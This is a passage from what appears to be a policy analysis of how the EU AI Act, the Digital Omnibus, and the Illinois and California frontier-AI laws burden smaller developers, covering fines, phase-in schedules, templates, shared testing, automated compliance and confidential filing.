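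Simplifying the paperwork saves smaller developers a limited amount because the code still calls for them to carry out the full risk assessment. The Future Society estimates that halving the cost of paperwork would cut the total compliance cost by only 18% for a model trained with 10^25 operations.

Two other concessions in the code depend on the model rather than the company's size. Under one of them, a provider can skip the security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable model, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. This helps developers behind the frontier, who are often smaller.

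The other concession probably helps established developers more. A provider can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks it already understands. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its model report, and it can sometimes skip the six-monthly updates. But the provider needs full insight into the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards. An established developer can use one of its own earlier models, while a start-up releasing its first model would need that level of access to another company's.

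### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended several concessions from SMEs to small mid-caps. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a growing company would otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as it stopped being an SME. The same kind of jump in obligations makes some firms bunch below a threshold.

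The Omnibus's main changes concern high-risk systems. Small mid-caps can now submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that certify products must accept, and can have quality management systems proportionate to their size. All SMEs can now set up such a system in a simplified way, an option the Act originally reserved for the very smallest companies.

Nobody has measured the savings from a simplified quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimate that employing one full-time person to oversee a quality management system costs €62,400 a year. If a simplified system needed that person only half the time, a company would save €31,200 a year, which matters to a firm with ten employees but hardly at all to one with 700. The saving may be smaller in practice because the amended Act still requires the same "degree of rigour" from everyone.

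None of this helps a start-up with its duties as a model developer. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, welcomes the changes but complains that the rules for general-purpose models were not similarly eased.

The AI Act's lower fine limits for smaller companies also do not apply to providers of general-purpose models. For most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps. Fines for providers of general-purpose models come from a different article, which has no lower limit for smaller companies and which the Omnibus did not amend.

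| Company's turnover | Maximum fine, high-risk system | Maximum fine, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million (SME) | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €100 million (small mid-cap) | €3 million, down from €15 million | €15 million |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €30 million |

A start-up with €20 million in turnover could therefore owe 25 times as much for a missing model document as for a breach involving a recruitment tool. Its lawyers and investors have to consider that possibility, even though regulators may never fine a small company anything close to the maximum. Applying the lower limit to model providers would do the public little harm as long as the fine still exceeded what a company saved by ignoring the rules. A fine of 3% of turnover, or €600,000 for this start-up, might not, since a serious testing programme can cost more than that.

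### Time to adjust

Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Developers get more than 90 days' notice because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million on September 1, 2028 becomes large on January 1, 2029 and has until April 1 to hire an auditor, which gives it seven months' notice.

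The delay to 2028 should ease the expected shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety and that safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The law firm suggests that companies experienced in cybersecurity audits could learn AI safety in time.

A longer or stepped phase-in would save more. The table uses the illustrative prices for a developer starting from nothing: $300,000 a year for paperwork, $950,000 for tests and $480,000 for an audit.

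| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $1.73 million | $1.73 million | $1.73 million | $5.19 million |
| Everything a year later | $0 | $1.73 million | $1.73 million | $3.46 million |
| Paperwork first, then tests, then audits | $0.30 million | $1.25 million | $1.73 million | $3.28 million |

The stepped schedule is slightly cheaper than a one-year delay and gives the public a safety framework from the start, though the first framework would describe a company that had hardly begun testing. The schedule saves $1.9 million over three years, which is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that grows from $500 million to $2 billion a year in that time and 3% for a start-up that stays at $20 million a year. Stepping would therefore do little under the present state laws, but it could matter under the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of some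 companies with very little revenue.

Legislators could go further and copy securities law, which exempts newly listed companies from an auditor's attestation for up to five years, though studies of the JOBS Act suggest that investors got less reliable information as a result. A developer with a five-year exemption could also release several generations of AI models before its first audit.

The design of a phase-in also affects who benefits. Illinois gives each developer 90 days from the date it qualifies, so a company that grows large in 2035 will get them too. The EU used fixed dates in a way that favors established companies over new ones. A provider whose general-purpose model was on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2027 to bring it into line, but a newer model has to comply from its release. For high-risk systems, the Omnibus confirms that a company can keep selling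 a product it launched before the rules apply, without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. (Products meant for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030.) A start-up that launches a competing product a month after the rules apply has to meet them in full.

It is unclear whether postponing a duty makes it cheaper to meet. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. According to its recitals, these delays risked raising costs significantly. ACT replies that a later deadline does not change the cost of compliance, which it estimates at hundreds of thousands of euros per product. Both can be right. Without standards, every company has to pay somebody to guess what the law means. Waiting until standards exist removes that expense but leaves the rest of the work unchanged.

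### Standard forms

A standard form saves a company from working out what a regulator wants. This most helps a developer with no earlier filings to copy and no lawyer who has done this before.

The EU's code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form. The provider uses it to record the model's licence, size, architecture, intended uses, training method, data sources, and computing and energy use. The provider keeps the form up to date for ten years, gives it to the AI Office on request, and must give companies that build on the model the parts they need within 14 days.

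A developer can therefore use one document to answer many customers. If all 20 customers in the earlier questionnaire example accepted the same form, the yearly cost would fall from $20,000 to $1,000. The EU applies the same idea in sustainability reporting, where it caps what buyers can demand from small suppliers. But the form reduces a developer's costs only if customers stop sending their own questions, and the code does not require them to stop.

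The form also has no section for the results of dangerous-capability tests, and writing those up is most of the work in a safety disclosure. California's and Illinois's acts do not include a template for a safety framework, so each developer has to turn ten statutory topics into its own document. A template would make frameworks cheaper to write and easier to compare, but it could also encourage companies to fill every box with the least that a lawyer would accept. A fixed list of headings with free text below them might be a sensible compromise. ACT says that its members asked the EU for more templates and practical tools but mostly got changes to the legal text.

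### Counting compliance with another law

California, New York and Illinois all let compliance with a federal standard count towards their own laws, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only Illinois allows this for more than incident reports.

| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| What the standard must include | Incident reporting at least as strict as the state's | The same, plus equivalent risk assessments and independent audits |
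| The state's role | May designate a standard | Must designate any that qualify |

In both states, the developer first declares that it will rely on the federal standard. After that, breaking the standard also violates state law. The standard can be a guidance document, so a developer that chooses to rely on it could turn voluntary federal advice into a binding duty.

So far the provisions have probably saved nobody any money. No federal rule now in force appears to qualify. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary. Latham & Watkins thinks the federal government would have to add requirements on audits, incidents and risk assessment to satisfy Illinois's law. Even then, California's version would save little, because developers seldom have an incident to report. Illinois's version could save $480,000 a year,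 at the illustrative price, if Congress required an audit and the state would otherwise have required a second one.

Neither California nor Illinois accepts compliance with the other's law, but using the same wording provides much of the same benefit. Connecticut has also copied California's whistleblower rules and thresholds, according to Wilson Sonsini. California and Illinois also prevent local rules from adding further duplication. California's act overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

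Mutual acceptance can let developers comply by meeting a weaker standard. California and Illinois guard against this by requiring a federal standard to be at least "substantially equivalent". California's Office of Emergency Services must withdraw its approval if the standard stops meeting that test.

### Shared testing

Public help with testing could save developers far more than a better form would. The illustrative test programme costs $950,000, of which $270,000 pays for computing and $680,000 pays specialist red-teamers and participants in uplift studies. Free computing would therefore cut the bill by at most 28%, while a government laboratory that did the red-teaming and uplift studies would cut it by 72%.

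Two such laboratories exist, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, but they concentrate on the leading developers. CAISI's known testing agreements are with five large developers that could pay for the tests themselves. This focus makes sense if the aim is to examine the riskiest models first, but it does little to lower a start-up's costs. Neither laboratory is known to offer smaller developers tests on request. CAISI can test an openly released model without an agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's, but it chooses which models to test.

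Smaller developers can, however, use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations, and anyone can download tests written for it. This saves engineering time, though the developer still has to pay for computing and for someone who can interpret the results. Public tests also become less reliable measures of what a model can do, because the model may have seen the answers in training once the questions are online. The most sensitive biology tests are also the least likely to be public.

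In Europe, the AI Office can now set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out AI systems with a regulator's guidance. SMEs and small mid-caps get priority access. The sandbox covers certain systems that the AI Office supervises, such as products built by the same company as the underlying model, so a start-up that sells a product based on its own model might qualify. ACT calls access "a promise, not yet a guarantee" because the entry requirements are not final.

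California's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, is further off and does not help with compliance at present. The part of SB 53 that provides for it takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Even then, according to the act's text as reproduced by AGORA, it creates only a consortium of 14 unpaid members, who must deliver a plan by January 1, 2027. The plan must include an estimate of the cluster's cost and recommendations on who may use it. The act does not reserve any computing for safety tests or for small developers.

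### Automated compliance

AI can already draft a transparency report from a developer's test records, and a small firm without a compliance department has the most to gain from this. Marino and Lane want to automate much more. They argue that AI systems change too fast for people to keep checking them by hand, and propose software with two parts. An "Inspector" checks whether a system complies with the law. If it finds a breach, it sends the details to a "Mechanic", which might clean a dataset, retrain a model or correct a document. The two repeat this process until the Inspector finds no breach.

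Marino and Lane's paper is a design for future research and doesn't measure savings, so it is more useful for understanding what could go wrong. The Inspector software needs complete and current information, some of which comes from outside suppliers whose claims the developer may be unable to verify. If a fact is missing, the software may label a system compliant when it is not. Marino and Lane consider this the worst kind of error because nobody then looks for the problem.

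A developer may tolerate more of these errors than the public would want. Suppose automation saves it $150,000 a year and its only concern is a $1 million penalty. It comes out ahead if the errors raise its yearly chance of paying that penalty by less than 15 percentage points. If the same errors could lead to a $1 billion disaster, society comes out ahead only if they raise the yearly chance of that disaster by less than 0.015 percentage points.

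Drafting safety frameworks cheaply with AI could also produce paperwork with little thought behind it. Senior staff who spend weeks writing a framework at least have to discuss how the company handles dangerous models. Software could write 80 fluent pages without that discussion. Regulators can use AI to read the result, and Illinois's machine-readable summaries are meant to make developers' claims easier to verify, but comparing a document with a company's conduct still requires access to the company.

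Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that a regulatory duty begin only once companies can automate compliance cheaply. A legislature could then pass a strict law now without burdening small firms before the tools were ready, and it would not have to guess in advance when the duty should begin.

The start date would depend heavily on which costs counted. Suppose a law took effect when compliance cost less than $50,000 a year, and automation halved the cost of paperwork every year. Paperwork costs would fall from $300,000 to $37,500 in three years, and the duty would begin. If the legislature also counted the $680,000 of human testing, the duty might not begin for decades unless AI also replaced the participants and specialists. Somebody would also have to measure the cost, and the companies with the best data would have a reason to exaggerate it. The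 largest drawback is that a dangerous model could arrive before a cheap way to report on it. The idea therefore suits routine paperwork better than incident reports, which are already short.

### Filing in confidence

A developer that files a document privately with a regulator does not have to decide what to hide from competitors and criminals. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) warns that lawyers will have to work out which parts of its protocols and test results a company can safely withhold, and that too much redaction may defeat the purpose of publishing. If this review took 100 hours of legal work a year at $500 an hour, confidential filing would save $50,000 annually. It could also protect a start-up whose main asset is a training method that a larger rival could copy.

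All three systems keep some filings confidential. California exempts incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use from its public records law. Illinois exempts these too, along with auditors' working papers and the unredacted audit report. Under the EU's code, providers give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports almost entirely unredacted, and publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

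But a regulator that promises to keep reports confidential can ask for more information. The European model report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of how the company plans to develop its models over the next six months. No company would willingly publish that outline. A small developer might save $50,000 on redaction but spend more than that writing the longer report.

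If developers filed their frameworks confidentially, the public could no longer check whether they followed them. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework only because the framework was public. Exempt start-ups would also lose documents that they can now read for free and forward to their customers. The regulator would have to check compliance itself. Under the Omnibus's recitals, the European Commission is to give the AI Office enough technical staff for its work. California relies much more on outsiders to notice violations. If it made frameworks confidential without hiring more experts, developers would save some legal fees, but hardly anyone would know whether they followed their frameworks.
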